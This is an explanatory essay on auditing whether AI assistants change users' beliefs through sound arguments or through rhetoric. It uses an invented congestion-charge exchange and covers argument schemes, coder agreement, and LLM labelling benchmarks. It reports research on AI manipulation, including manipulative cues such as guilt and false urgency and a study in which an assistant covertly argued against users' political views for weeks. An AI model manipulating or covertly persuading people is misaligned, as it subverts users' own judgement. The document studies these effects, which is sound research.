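# Auditing whether AI-induced belief change rests on sound arguments or on rhetoric

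## What does it mean for a change of belief to rest on argument?

People now discuss politics, health and money with AI assistants, which are chat programs built on large language models, and these conversations can change what people believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems shifted opinions further than elite competitive debaters did. Most research on such persuasion measures how far a belief moved. An auditor also examines the reasons the assistant gave, judges whether they were good, and tries to find out whether they caused the change. This work draws on logic, psychology, computer science and argumentation theory, the study of how people argue in practice.

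An invented exchange shows what an auditor has to work with. A user, Dana, rates the statement "Our city should charge drivers to enter the centre" at 40 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). She tells the assistant that the charge looks to her like a tax on commuters. The assistant calls this a thoughtful worry, then says that a neighbouring city introduced the same charge three years ago and traffic in its centre fell by 15% within a year. It concludes that a charge here would probably clear the streets too. Dana asks a few more questions, gets friendly answers, and then rates the statement at 60.

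Her rating has risen 20 points, but we can't tell why from that number alone. She may have taken the neighbouring city as evidence. The compliment may have made her more receptive, the percentage may have made the assistant look like an expert, or she may have guessed that the researchers were hoping for a higher number. Her rating could have risen just as far if the assistant had made up the 15%.

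An auditor can take the case apart with four questions:

1. Are the premises true? Traffic in the neighbouring city either fell by 15% or it did not.
2. Do they support the conclusion? A fall there is a reason to expect a fall here only if the two cities are alike in the ways that matter, such as how many drivers could take a train instead.
3. Did the assistant leave out anything important? If the neighbouring city also opened a tram line that year, the tram may explain the fall.
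4. Did these reasons move the person?

A fact-checker can often use a search to settle whether the premises are true. Deciding whether they support the conclusion takes judgement, and spotting an omission takes knowledge of the subject that no transcript contains. Finding out what Dana was thinking is harder still and requires an experiment.

### Sound arguments and defeasible ones

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. This support can be stronger or weaker. In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. For example, if every bus in the city is electric and the number 5 is a city bus, then the number 5 must be electric. A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are true.

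By that standard the assistant's argument fails, since traffic could fall in one city and not in another. Adding a premise, such as that whatever cuts traffic in one city cuts it in every city, would make the argument valid. But that premise is false, so the argument would still be unsound.

Most everyday reasoning is defeasible. Koons, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, applies the term to reasoning whose argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so the premises support the conclusion but further information may still defeat it. A prosecutor reasons defeasibly when arguing that the defendant's guilt best explains the evidence, and so does a person who expects the sun to rise in the east tomorrow because it always has. For conversations about policy or health, it is more useful to call an argument sound in an everyday sense, when its premises are true and give real but defeasible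 support to the conclusion. Requiring deductive validity, which some philosophers still treat as the main test of any argument, would rule out nearly every argument in these conversations, good or bad.

Defeasibility is also why an auditor has to ask about omissions. Adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid, a property logicians call monotonicity, but a new premise can weaken an everyday argument. Once Dana hears about the tram line, the 15% supports the conclusion much less, although it is still true. Checking every sentence the assistant wrote would therefore not be enough, because the assistant may have left out the fact that matters.

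Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a deliberate version of this, which he calls rational manipulation. The persuader sincerely believes a thesis and can justify it. He never lies, but he withholds a true fact because he fears it might mislead his listener into doubting the thesis.

Every answer leaves out almost everything that could be said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that even plain nutrition labels may steer shoppers towards health and away from taste through the choice of what to print. It also argues that some steering being unavoidable does not make all steering acceptable. Passengers on a packed subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't permit anyone to bump a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview. An auditor who cannot establish what a language model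 intended, if it intended anything, can still ask whether the missing fact would have weakened the support for the conclusion.

### Having a good reason and being moved by it

Suppose the assistant passes the checks for truth, support and omission. Dana now has a good reason to favour the charge, but that reason may have had nothing to do with her change of mind. Philosophers discuss this gap in terms of the epistemic basing relation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* gives the example of Anna and Barry, who have equally good evidence. Only Anna's belief rests on good reasons, and intuitively hers is the better belief.

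Most accounts of basing are causal, meaning that a belief rests on a reason only if the reason produces or sustains it. The best-known objection is a case from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A superstitious lawyer believes, because of a card reading, that his client is innocent of the last of eight murders. He then works through the evidence and finds a complicated argument that shows the client is innocent. He recognises that the argument is correct, but the crimes are so grisly, and he wants so strongly to see one culprit for all eight, that only his faith in the cards can sustain his belief. Lehrer thought that the lawyer could still know, through the argument, that his client is innocent. Alvin Goldman replied that someone who believes this solely because of the cards does not know it. An audit of persuasion has to use the causal view whoever is right about knowledge, because its purpose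 is to find out what changed the belief.

On Kevin McCain's version of the causal view, one thing causes another, roughly, if changing the first would change the second in a regular way. This definition is easy to turn into an experiment. Researchers could give some users the assistant's reply with the traffic figure and others the same reply without it, then compare how much each group's beliefs change.

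Two complications from the philosophical literature also apply. First, a user may have five good reasons for a belief and hold it just as firmly after losing any one of them, even though each was helping to support it. Second, a reason can cause a belief without being its basis. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he spills his tea on his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing her helped to cause the belief, but it is not his evidence for it.

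Dana could be in his situation. If the percentage merely made the assistant look expert, removing it would reduce her change of mind even though she never weighed it as evidence. A better experiment would also vary whether the figure bears on the conclusion, while keeping the reply's appearance the same. People who respond to the reason should then change their minds less when the figure is irrelevant.

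### Rhetoric and the look of logic

For an audit, rhetoric means the features of a message that persuade by means other than the support its premises give the conclusion, such as tone, flattery or loaded words. Aristotle used the term more broadly, for the ability to see what is possibly persuasive in any given case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, he thought a speech could persuade through the speaker's character, the listeners' emotions or the argument itself.

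Aristotle thought that honest people need rhetoric. In his view, even a speaker with the most exact knowledge cannot teach a courtroom crowd as one teaches a student, and someone who loses a just case through poor speaking is partly to blame. Aristotle objected to slander, and to pity or anger that had no bearing on the matter before the court.

This applies to assistants too. If the figure from the neighbouring city is accurate and relevant, clear writing will help the user understand it, and a user who feels insulted is likely to stop reading. Emotion can even be part of taking a reason seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body are not obviously manipulative, even when the viewer learns nothing new from them. Researchers who rate arguments therefore score logic and rhetoric separately. *Argument Quality Assessment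 with Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a scheme in which logical quality depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, while rhetorical quality depends on factors such as clarity, credibility and emotional appeal. A warm, well-written reply may score high or low on logic.

A cold, orderly message can also persuade without a sound argument. Aristotle's third means of persuasion, argument, includes speech that only seems to prove its point, and he held that people are most easily persuaded when they think they have seen a proof. Numbered points, a "therefore" and a percentage can give that impression even when the premises have nothing to do with the conclusion.

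A fallacy is an argument that looks like good support for its conclusion but isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people miss fallacies partly because most of them resemble a legitimate argument. For example, questioning a witness's honesty is relevant only when the case depends on the witness's word. Some bad arguments are even sound in the logician's sense. "The charge is good policy, therefore the charge is good policy" is valid, and it is sound if the charge is good policy, but it gives Dana no reason to change her mind.

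### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation concerns what a message does to the listener's ability to think, whereas rhetoric is a property of the message itself. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) try to define manipulation closely enough to test for it. They treat both rational persuasion and manipulation as forms of persuasion. On their definition, AI output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to convince them by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade their decision-making. Deception, which instils a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

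The later paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's own scrutiny. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) similarly describes persuasion as giving people reasons they "can inspect (and of course reject)".

The compliment to Dana is rhetoric by any definition. Whether it was manipulation depends on whether it dulled her judgement, which is hard for an observer to tell. El-Sayed and colleagues call the theoretical distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation important but "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about his body. Trust and rapport are also ambiguous, because they make people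 both more open to good arguments and easier to manipulate. The researchers count even a flawless argument as manipulation masked as rational persuasion if its jargon is beyond the person it addresses.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. If manipulation has to bypass reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then guilt trips and nagging do not qualify, because their targets notice them. If any non-rational influence is enough, then dressing smartly for an interview is manipulation. Claudia Mills proposed that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", knowing them to be bad. Her proposal suits an audit better than most because an auditor can check the reasons. But it does not cover plain peer pressure, which offers no disguised reasons, and it is hard to establish what a language model knows about its own arguments.

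The DeepMind researchers avoid some of this difficulty by separating process measures, which capture how the assistant tried to persuade, from outcome measures, which capture what the person believed or did afterwards. In experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model to check the replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. Their process measure was the share of replies with at least one cue. For outcomes, they recorded whether participants' ratings changed and whether participants then acted, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The process and outcome results did not consistently match.

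The quality of the process need not match the quality of the outcome. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone with good but incomplete information cooks a nutritious meal for a child who is allergic to one of the ingredients. Manipulation can also fail, or push a person towards something true. Of the four audit questions, those about truth, support and omission concern the process. The fourth, whether the reasons moved the person, concerns the link between process and outcome, so measuring only the process or only the outcome can't answer it.

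### Measuring how far a belief moved

Most experiments on belief change follow the same routine. Participants rate a claim, usually from 0 to 100, and are randomly assigned to talk with a persuading assistant or to join a control group. Everyone then rates the claim again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the persuasive effect as the difference between the two groups' average opinions at the end.

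Suppose users like Dana start at an average of 40 and finish at 52, while the control group starts at 40 and finishes at 44. The users rose by 12 points, but 4 of those would have appeared anyway, from second thoughts, careless first answers or a wish to please the researchers, so the effect is 8 points. Random assignment makes this subtraction fair because it leaves the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. Because the effect is also an average, nobody can tell how much of Dana's own 20-point change the assistant caused. That would require knowing what she would have answered without the conversation.

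How to interpret the measured effect depends on what the control group does. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison with human persuaders, had the control group chat with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic. *DeliberationBench* (2026) used a chat about travel because half of its twelve topics were about chatbots, and talking to one might itself have changed people's views. Akbulut and colleagues instead had control participants read cards with one-sided arguments, so their results show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. A difference of zero in their study would not mean that nobody had changed their mind.

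Whether a belief counts as changed also depends on the scoring. The same study counted participants who started out opposed to the assistant's goal as having changed only if their rating crossed 50. Dana's move from 40 to 60 would therefore count as a change, while a much larger move from 10 to 45 would not.

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments, which measure what a persuasive conversation does once it happens. Most studies ask for the second rating minutes after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) followed up with participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, remained. In everyday use, the conversation may never take place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gave some participants an assistant that quietly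 argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had a single, openly persuasive chat as part of a survey. The single chat moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions vary), about ten times as far as the 0.034 from eight weeks with the assistant. Four in ten people with the assistant never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

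### Measuring whether judges agree

Participants provide the ratings, but someone else has to judge whether a reply's claims are true and supported, and what it leaves out. Two careful people can disagree about the same reply, so researchers have several people, called coders, label the same material using shared rules, then check how often their labels match.

Say that two coders read 100 reasons from transcripts. Each flags 10 as fallacious, and they agree on 4 of those.

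| | Coder B flags | Coder B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A flags | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Coder A does not flag | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They gave the same label to 88 of the 100 reasons. But two coders who each flagged 10 reasons at random would agree nearly as often. Both would flag a given reason with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, and both would pass over it with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so chance alone produces 82% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room the coders filled:

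kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. These two coders' agreement was a third of the way from chance to perfect. If each had flagged 50 of the 100 reasons and they had still matched on 88, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.76. A raw percentage therefore means little without knowing how common the flagged feature is. A high kappa also doesn't prove that the coders are right, because both could be making the same mistake.

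For software that labels reasons automatically, researchers usually report a different score, macro-F1, which compares the software's labels with a reference set. For each category, precision is the share of the software's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the real cases that it finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

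If coder A's labels are the reference and a program produced coder B's, the program's precision and recall for the fallacious reasons are both 4 out of 10, and its F1 is 0.40. For the other reasons, both are 84 out of 90, and F1 is 0.93. Macro-F1 is about 0.67. A program that never flags a fallacy would match coder A on 90 reasons instead of 88, but its F1 for fallacies would be 0 and its macro-F1 would be 0.47.

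## How do argument schemes test a reason, and do coders agree on them?

Argument schemes give an auditor some structure for judging whether a reply's premises support its conclusion. Each scheme describes a common pattern of everyday inference and comes with questions to ask before accepting an argument of that kind. The auditor chooses the questions by identifying the pattern, so the method can be no more reliable than that identification.

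### Schemes and their critical questions

Argument schemes go back to Aristotle's topics, which were general patterns of inference that a speaker could draw on. Argumentation theorists returned to the idea in the 1960s. The most influential catalogue is now *Argumentation Schemes*, a 2008 book by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, which lists more than 60 patterns of defeasible reasoning. Each pattern has typical premises, a conclusion and a set of critical questions for testing whether a particular use of it holds up.

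Four of these schemes are enough to analyse a short message about a policy. The table condenses their premises and conclusions, taken from *Mining Complex Patterns of Argumentative Reasoning in Natural Language Dialogue* (Ruiz-Dolz, Kikteva and Lawrence, 2025), and Walton's questions, which *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) reworded to sound more natural.

| Scheme | Premises | Conclusion | Critical questions |
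|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | E is an expert in the field that claim A belongs to. E asserts A. | A is true. | Is E a genuine expert in this field? Did E really assert A? Is there a quotation, or a source to check? Could a paraphrase have dropped an important qualification? Is the statement clear? Does A belong to E's field? Do other experts agree? Does A fit the known evidence? |
| Consequences | Doing A will plausibly have good (or bad) results. | People should (or should not) do A. | How likely are those results, and on what evidence? What other results matter? |
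| Cause to effect | Generally, when A happens, B happens. A happens in this case. | B will happen in this case. | How strong is the generalisation? Could other factors interfere in this case? |
| Analogy | Case 1 is similar to case 2. A is true in case 1. | A is true in case 2. | Are the cases similar in the respect that matters? Is A true in case 1? Do any differences weaken the comparison? Is there another similar case where A is false? |

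The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of weakness that critical questions can expose. A rebutting fact is a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an undercutting fact is a reason to doubt that the premises support it. If Dana's city had once tried a charge and traffic had risen, that would rebut the assistant's claim that a charge would clear the streets. The neighbouring city's new tram line would only undercut the argument, since a charge might still reduce traffic in Dana's city.

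The questions also help auditors find omissions. An auditor who has never heard of the tram can still ask whether the two cities differ in a relevant way, and then look for differences.

One alternative to Walton's catalogue of individual patterns is Jean Wagemans's periodic table of arguments, which sorts arguments by a few basic features, such as whether the premise and the conclusion each state a fact, a value or a policy. In *Beyond Recognising Entailment*, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan (2024) built an annotation tool and a dataset for the periodic table. They found that language models struggled to rewrite arguments in the standard form used for their analysis. Most available datasets use Walton's schemes, so most of the evidence on reliability concerns those schemes.

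### Working through a three-sentence message

Suppose that the assistant had sent Dana this message about the charge:

> Transport economists say that charging drivers reduces congestion. Traffic in the centre of the neighbouring city fell by 15% in the year after its charge began. Fewer cars would give your streets cleaner air, so the charge deserves your support.

An auditor begins by splitting the message into separate reasons. Its three sentences contain four:

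1. Economists say that charging drivers reduces congestion, so it does.
2. Traffic fell in the neighbouring city after its charge began, so a charge would reduce traffic here.
3. There would be fewer cars here, so the air would be cleaner.
4. The air would be cleaner, so Dana should support the charge.

The last sentence of the message contains two reasons, because cleaner air is the conclusion of one and the premise of the other. The assistant assumed that a charge would reduce traffic in Dana's own city when it wrote "fewer cars", but it never stated this.

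The next step is to restore what the assistant left unstated. An argument with a missing premise or conclusion is an enthymeme. People use enthymemes in nearly all conversation because spelling out what everyone accepts is tedious. The appeal to economists assumes that they are experts on congestion, which few people would dispute. The comparison with the neighbouring city assumes that the two cities are alike in the relevant ways and that the charge caused the fall, although the assistant mentions only that the fall followed the charge. The claim about air assumes that fewer cars generally mean cleaner air, and the last reason assumes that cleaner air is good.

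*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes two ways that restoring premises can go wrong. An auditor can make any argument valid by adding a sentence of the form "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion". In Dana's message, that sentence would be "if traffic fell there, it will fall here", which completes the argument, but the auditor learns nothing about it. The auditor can also add too much. The assistant never claimed that whatever cuts traffic in one city cuts it in every city, so attributing that claim to it would create a straw man, a distorted version of the argument that is easier to attack.

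Pastor and Oostdijk use schemes to avoid these mistakes. Their annotators may restore a premise only if it fills a gap in a recognisable pattern. The analogy scheme includes a premise about similarity, so the auditor adds that the two cities are similar. The assistant's argument needs this premise, and someone can investigate whether it is true. Pastor and Oostdijk also require the completed argument to be logically valid, but only to check that no step remains unstated. They do not treat validity as evidence that the reconstruction is faithful.

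An argument's unstated premise may matter most, and a fact-checker who looks only at the written sentences would miss it. Pastor and Oostdijk discuss someone who refuses a COVID vaccine because she hopes to have babies one day. Her reason supports her refusal only if vaccines cause infertility, which she never says. They also cite research by Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues on Italian campaign slogans. Voters largely let contestable claims pass when a slogan implied them, but objected at once when pilot versions stated the same claims openly. One explanation is that people who fill in a premise themselves come to regard it as their own idea.

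With the gaps filled, the auditor can label the schemes and put the critical questions.

| Reason | Scheme | Answered in the message | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists say charging works | Expert opinion | The statement is clear, concerns the economists' own field and fits the traffic figure. | Which economists? Where did they say it, and with what qualifications? Do others agree? |
| Traffic fell next door | Analogy | The message gives a figure for the fall. | Are the cities alike? Did anything else change there? Has a charge failed in a similar city? |
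| Fewer cars, cleaner air | Cause to effect | Nothing | How strong is the link? Could drivers' detours pollute other streets? |
| Cleaner air, so support the charge | Consequences | Nothing | How likely is the improvement? What would the charge cost commuters? |

The four schemes have 16 critical questions between them, and on a generous count the message contains answers to four. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, includes a measure that divides the number of questions answered by the number that apply. Here it would be 4/16, or 0.25. This measure is crude because whether the economists' statement is clear counts as much as whether the two cities are alike. Half of the questions also concern the first sentence, only because Walton's list for experts is long. *TRACE* uses schemes to screen arguments and relies on further tests for the verdict.

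The cost to commuters matters especially because Dana had already told the assistant that the charge looked to her like a tax on them. If the assistant argues from consequences but mentions only the good ones, it hasn't answered her objection.

### Why the label is not a verdict

Suppose the auditor investigates the open questions and finds that the economists wrote a careful review of many cities, that both cities have good trains and that nothing else changed in the neighboring city. Dana then had good, though defeasible, reasons to expect less traffic. Suppose instead that the "economists" were two consultants for a company that sells toll cameras, and that the tram opened in the same month as the charge. Her reasons were then weak, even though the four labels are the same in both cases.

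Some argument schemes describe patterns with a bad reputation. The 24 schemes that Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues used include personal attack, sunk costs, threat and slippery slope. They also include allegation of bias, which an auditor would be using fairly in pointing out who paid the consultants. Many fallacies are ordinary schemes used where the critical questions have bad answers, so identifying the scheme is not enough to tell whether an argument is fallacious.

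Auditors can also ask the model the critical questions. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a protocol for testing moral reasoning in which the examiner identifies the model's argument scheme, asks the matching questions and scores the replies. The protocol draws on Walton's view that revising a position is a legitimate part of arguing, though a discussion becomes pointless if someone hedges forever or never retracts anything.

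This would show whether the assistant could name its economists, but less about Dana, because the assistant's later answer to an examiner played no part in changing her mind.

### Do experts choose the same scheme?

The labels were easy to assign in the invented message because it was written for the purpose. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues applied the schemes to 891 real arguments from five 2021 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC political debate programme. Earlier researchers had marked which statements supported which, so two members of the team only had to choose each argument's scheme from a list of 24.

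The team could assign one of the 24 schemes to only 441 of the 891 arguments, though the resulting set, QT-Schemes, is still the largest collection of its kind. Some of the other 450 arguments may fit schemes outside the 24, but an auditor working from the same list would have no critical questions to ask about them. The coders were specialists and had the definitions in front of them, yet when the team checked agreement on 12% of the data, kappa was only 0.39.

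Labels from other projects can be just as puzzling. Calvo Figueras and Agerri took 60 arguments that other researchers had labelled in two collections of spoken debate. For nine of the arguments, neither of the two annotators could see how the text fitted the scheme it had been assigned.

Coders disagree partly because the schemes overlap. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?*, give the example "Masks reduce Covid transmission according to WHO", from a debate about the right not to wear one. It appeals to an expert body, but it also implies that people should wear masks because of the good results. The first sentence of Dana's message also puts a causal claim inside an appeal to experts. The catalogue is also very fine-grained. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a part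 of it that has six variants of practical reasoning, which goes from a goal to a means of achieving it. Finer distinctions produce questions that fit the argument better, but they also give coders more ways to disagree.

Coders disagree about unstated premises too. Pastor and Oostdijk had five trained annotators search 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration for enthymemes, with at least three people reading each tweet. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa but allows for more than two coders. On whether a tweet contained an enthymeme, alpha was 0.52 overall and ranged from 0.32 to 0.76 between batches. The guidelines were the same throughout, and the researchers attribute most of the spread to which annotators were coding.

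Even annotators who agreed that something was missing did not always agree on what it was. One tweet angrily accused officials of using false data to recommend children's vaccines. One annotator supplied the premise that using false data is an outrage that demands action. Another supplied a broader premise, that manipulating data while suppressing scrutiny serves an agenda of control. A third found no enthymeme. Pastor and Oostdijk argue that such differences often reflect legitimate readings, but that some are mistakes by tired annotators. Annotators completed about seven or eight tweets an hour, and most found more than two hours a day excruciating.

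They suggest keeping annotators' disagreement instead of settling it by majority vote. A model they trained on the spread of annotators' answers found 71% of the enthymemes in a small test set, against 61% for one trained on majority labels, although the two also differed in their training objective. An auditor could likewise record several reconstructions of a message. But to explain a change of belief, an auditor needs the premise that the user supplied. Coders can only guess at it, so it would be better to ask Dana what she thought the 15% showed.

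For now, if researchers coded each reason once and treated the label as fact, many labels would be wrong, and these errors would tend to weaken any measured correlation between schemes and belief change.

### How well do language models label schemes?

Hand-coding thousands of conversations is expensive, so researchers would like software to do it. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues tested several language models on one *Question Time* episode, using the other four for training and examples. With more than 20 schemes to choose from, Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, had the best macro-F1, at 29.4 out of 100. The team then grouped the schemes into eight families of similar patterns. With the schemes grouped this way, RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that the team had trained for the task, scored 62.3, while the best general-purpose model scored 34.7.

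The low score for individual schemes is also unstable. The test episode had about 100 labelled arguments, and nine schemes, including expert opinion and analogy, appeared only once each. Macro-F1 weights every scheme equally, so a mistake on the only analogy counts as much as failing on all 25 arguments to the best explanation. The episode contained no arguments from consequences, so the score doesn't measure performance on that scheme, which is likely to matter in conversations about policy.

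Families of schemes are easier to recognise than individual schemes, but knowing only the family makes it harder for the auditor to choose which questions to ask. Expert opinion and witness testimony belong to the same family, and many of the same questions suit both. But cause to effect shares a family with arguments from an established rule, where it makes little sense to ask whether other factors might interfere with the effect. The researchers also asked the general-purpose models to explain their choices. Some correct labels came with explanations that quoted the wrong part of the argument, which makes those answers less impressive.

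Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues at King's College London tested seven models on two collections of arguments. EthiX contains 686 arguments that people wrote on Kialo, a website for structured debates, and covers seven common schemes. NLAS contains 1,893 arguments that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated by following Walton's definitions. Four schemes appear in both collections, so the models' results on those schemes can be compared directly.

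| Material | Categories | Best macro-F1 (0 to 1) | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Schemes, live television debate | More than 20 schemes | 0.29 | Llama 3.3 |
| QT-Schemes, live television debate | 8 families | 0.62 | RoBERTa, trained for the task |
| EthiX, human-written online debate | 7 schemes | 0.65 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| EthiX, shared schemes only | 4 schemes | 0.72 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
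| NLAS, machine-written textbook arguments | The same 4 schemes | 1.00 | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro |

The models scored perfectly on one collection and 0.72 on the other with the same four labels, which suggests that they recognised the wording of the textbook arguments more than the reasoning. An NLAS argument about cannabis has a "Major Premise" stating that a named doctor is an expert in neuroscience, a "Minor Premise" reporting what she asserts, and a labelled conclusion. The remark about masks and the WHO has none of these markers. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues found the same gap when they trained RoBERTa on complete NLAS arguments and tested it on *Question Time*, where it scored 1.0 out of 100 for individual schemes.

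The best result on EthiX came from a prompt with two examples of each scheme and descriptions written by ChatGPT. Walton's formal definitions helped less there, and telling a model to reason step by step often made no difference or lowered its score. Claude's 0.65 was only slightly above the 0.63 that earlier researchers got from ERNIE, a smaller, older type of language model. Across both collections, models most often mislabelled arguments from cause to effect, which they tended to confuse with arguments from consequences or from example. The assistant combined those schemes in its last sentence to Dana.

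About half of the EthiX arguments are enthymemes, which leave a premise or conclusion unstated. This caused Claude less trouble than one might expect, with a score of 0.62 on these arguments alone. But most of them lack only a conclusion, which a model can infer from the debate question in its prompt. The message to Dana leaves out the premise that the cities are similar, and no debate question supplies it.

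Most of the models behind these results date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The nearest newer evidence, *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), covers models up to GPT-5.2 and finds that the GPT family outperforms Llama and DeepSeek. However, it tests sorting arguments into broader classes, so it does not show whether GPT-5.2 can tell an analogy from an example. A 2026 model may well score far higher on EthiX, but it would still be scored against labels that experts dispute. If two experts differ on a large share of arguments, a model cannot agree with both of them on those arguments.

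### Does an assistant write like a textbook or like a debater?

Because of the gap between 0.72 and 1.00, it matters which kind of prose an assistant's writing resembles. The NLAS arguments are not a fair sample of how assistants write, even though they came from two chat models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers had the models fill in Walton's templates, which made the arguments easy to label. An assistant talking to Dana has no such instructions.

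Her message falls somewhere between the two. It has complete sentences, names its type of source and marks its final conclusion with "so", which would probably make it easier for a model than a heated exchange on television. But it is closer to EthiX in that it leaves out two conclusions and several premises, and runs a causal argument into an argument from consequences without a break.

Longer replies are also harder to code because much of an assistant's text may not argue explicitly. *Argument Collapse* (2026), a study of how language models write about public debates, labels a paragraph as argumentation only if the paragraph itself draws an inference. A paragraph that just reports facts counts as exposition, even if those facts support an argument elsewhere in the essay. If an assistant gave Dana five paragraphs of traffic statistics and drew no inference from them, a coder would have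 to decide which conclusion each figure supported before looking for a scheme, and that conclusion might appear only in her question.

Television debates, Kialo posts, tweets and template-based arguments are substitutes for the real assistant replies that an auditor would code. To use a model for this work, a team would need to have people label a sample of those replies, report how well the labelers agreed, and test the model on that sample.

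### Can auditors ask the questions without agreeing on the label?

A scheme label is useful mainly because it leads to critical questions, so Calvo Figueras and Agerri proposed generating the questions directly. In critical-question generation, a model reads an argumentative text and writes the questions a reader should ask before accepting it. The model needs no up-to-date knowledge of the topic because it does not have to answer the questions.

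Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) gave 21 passages of political debate to two small open models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, and collected 495 questions. Only 137 (28%) were relevant to the passage, connected to an identifiable argument and capable of weakening it. Others criticised positions that the speaker did not hold, brought in new topics or could have applied to any argument.

Walton's lists lack many of the valid questions. When the researchers paired valid questions with the arguments they challenged, only 52 of the 207 pairs matched a question on the list for that argument's scheme. About a sixth of them involved a request for a definition, which none of the lists includes. For Dana's message, one such question is what "the centre" covers, because traffic there could fall by 15% if drivers moved to the streets just outside it. None of the 16 questions in the table asks directly about the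 boundary.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) later built a larger benchmark in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*. It contains 220 passages from political debates, online discussions and consultations on airline rules, with 4,976 questions, some from Walton's templates and some from Llama 3. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled a question useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and invalid if it could not. The labellers judged 61% of the questions useful. After three rounds of improving the guidelines, their agreement (kappa) was 0.54.

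The researchers then had 11 models write three questions for each of 34 harder passages. On average, 42% to 57% of a model's questions were useful, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest. These figures are probably a little low, because a question counted as a failure if it matched nothing in the reference set. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the same data in which the best of 13 teams scored 67.6.

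A kappa of 0.54 is higher than the 0.39 for scheme labels, but the comparison is rough because the texts and the number of categories differ. There is good reason to expect an improvement, because coders can agree on the question about the tram without agreeing on the label. One coder may see the sentence about the neighbouring city as an analogy and another as a causal argument, but both can ask whether anything else changed there that year.

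Schemes are still useful, however. The 2025 benchmark contains only passages in which earlier researchers had found a scheme, and Walton's templates supplied part of the reference set. Three of the four best teams in the competition used scheme annotations. The winning entry, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025), used one small model to write questions and another to pick the best three, and compared prompts with and without schemes. Without schemes, 57.7% of the chosen questions were useful, and with schemes, 56.5% were. Pooling questions from both prompts raised the figure to 62.4%. Walton's lists seem to work better as a source of extra questions than as templates to fill in.

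A useful question also does not show that an argument is bad. Almost any three-sentence message leaves useful questions open, even when the answers would all favour the charge. Coders still have to decide whether the assistant answered a question elsewhere in the conversation and, if it did not, how much that matters.

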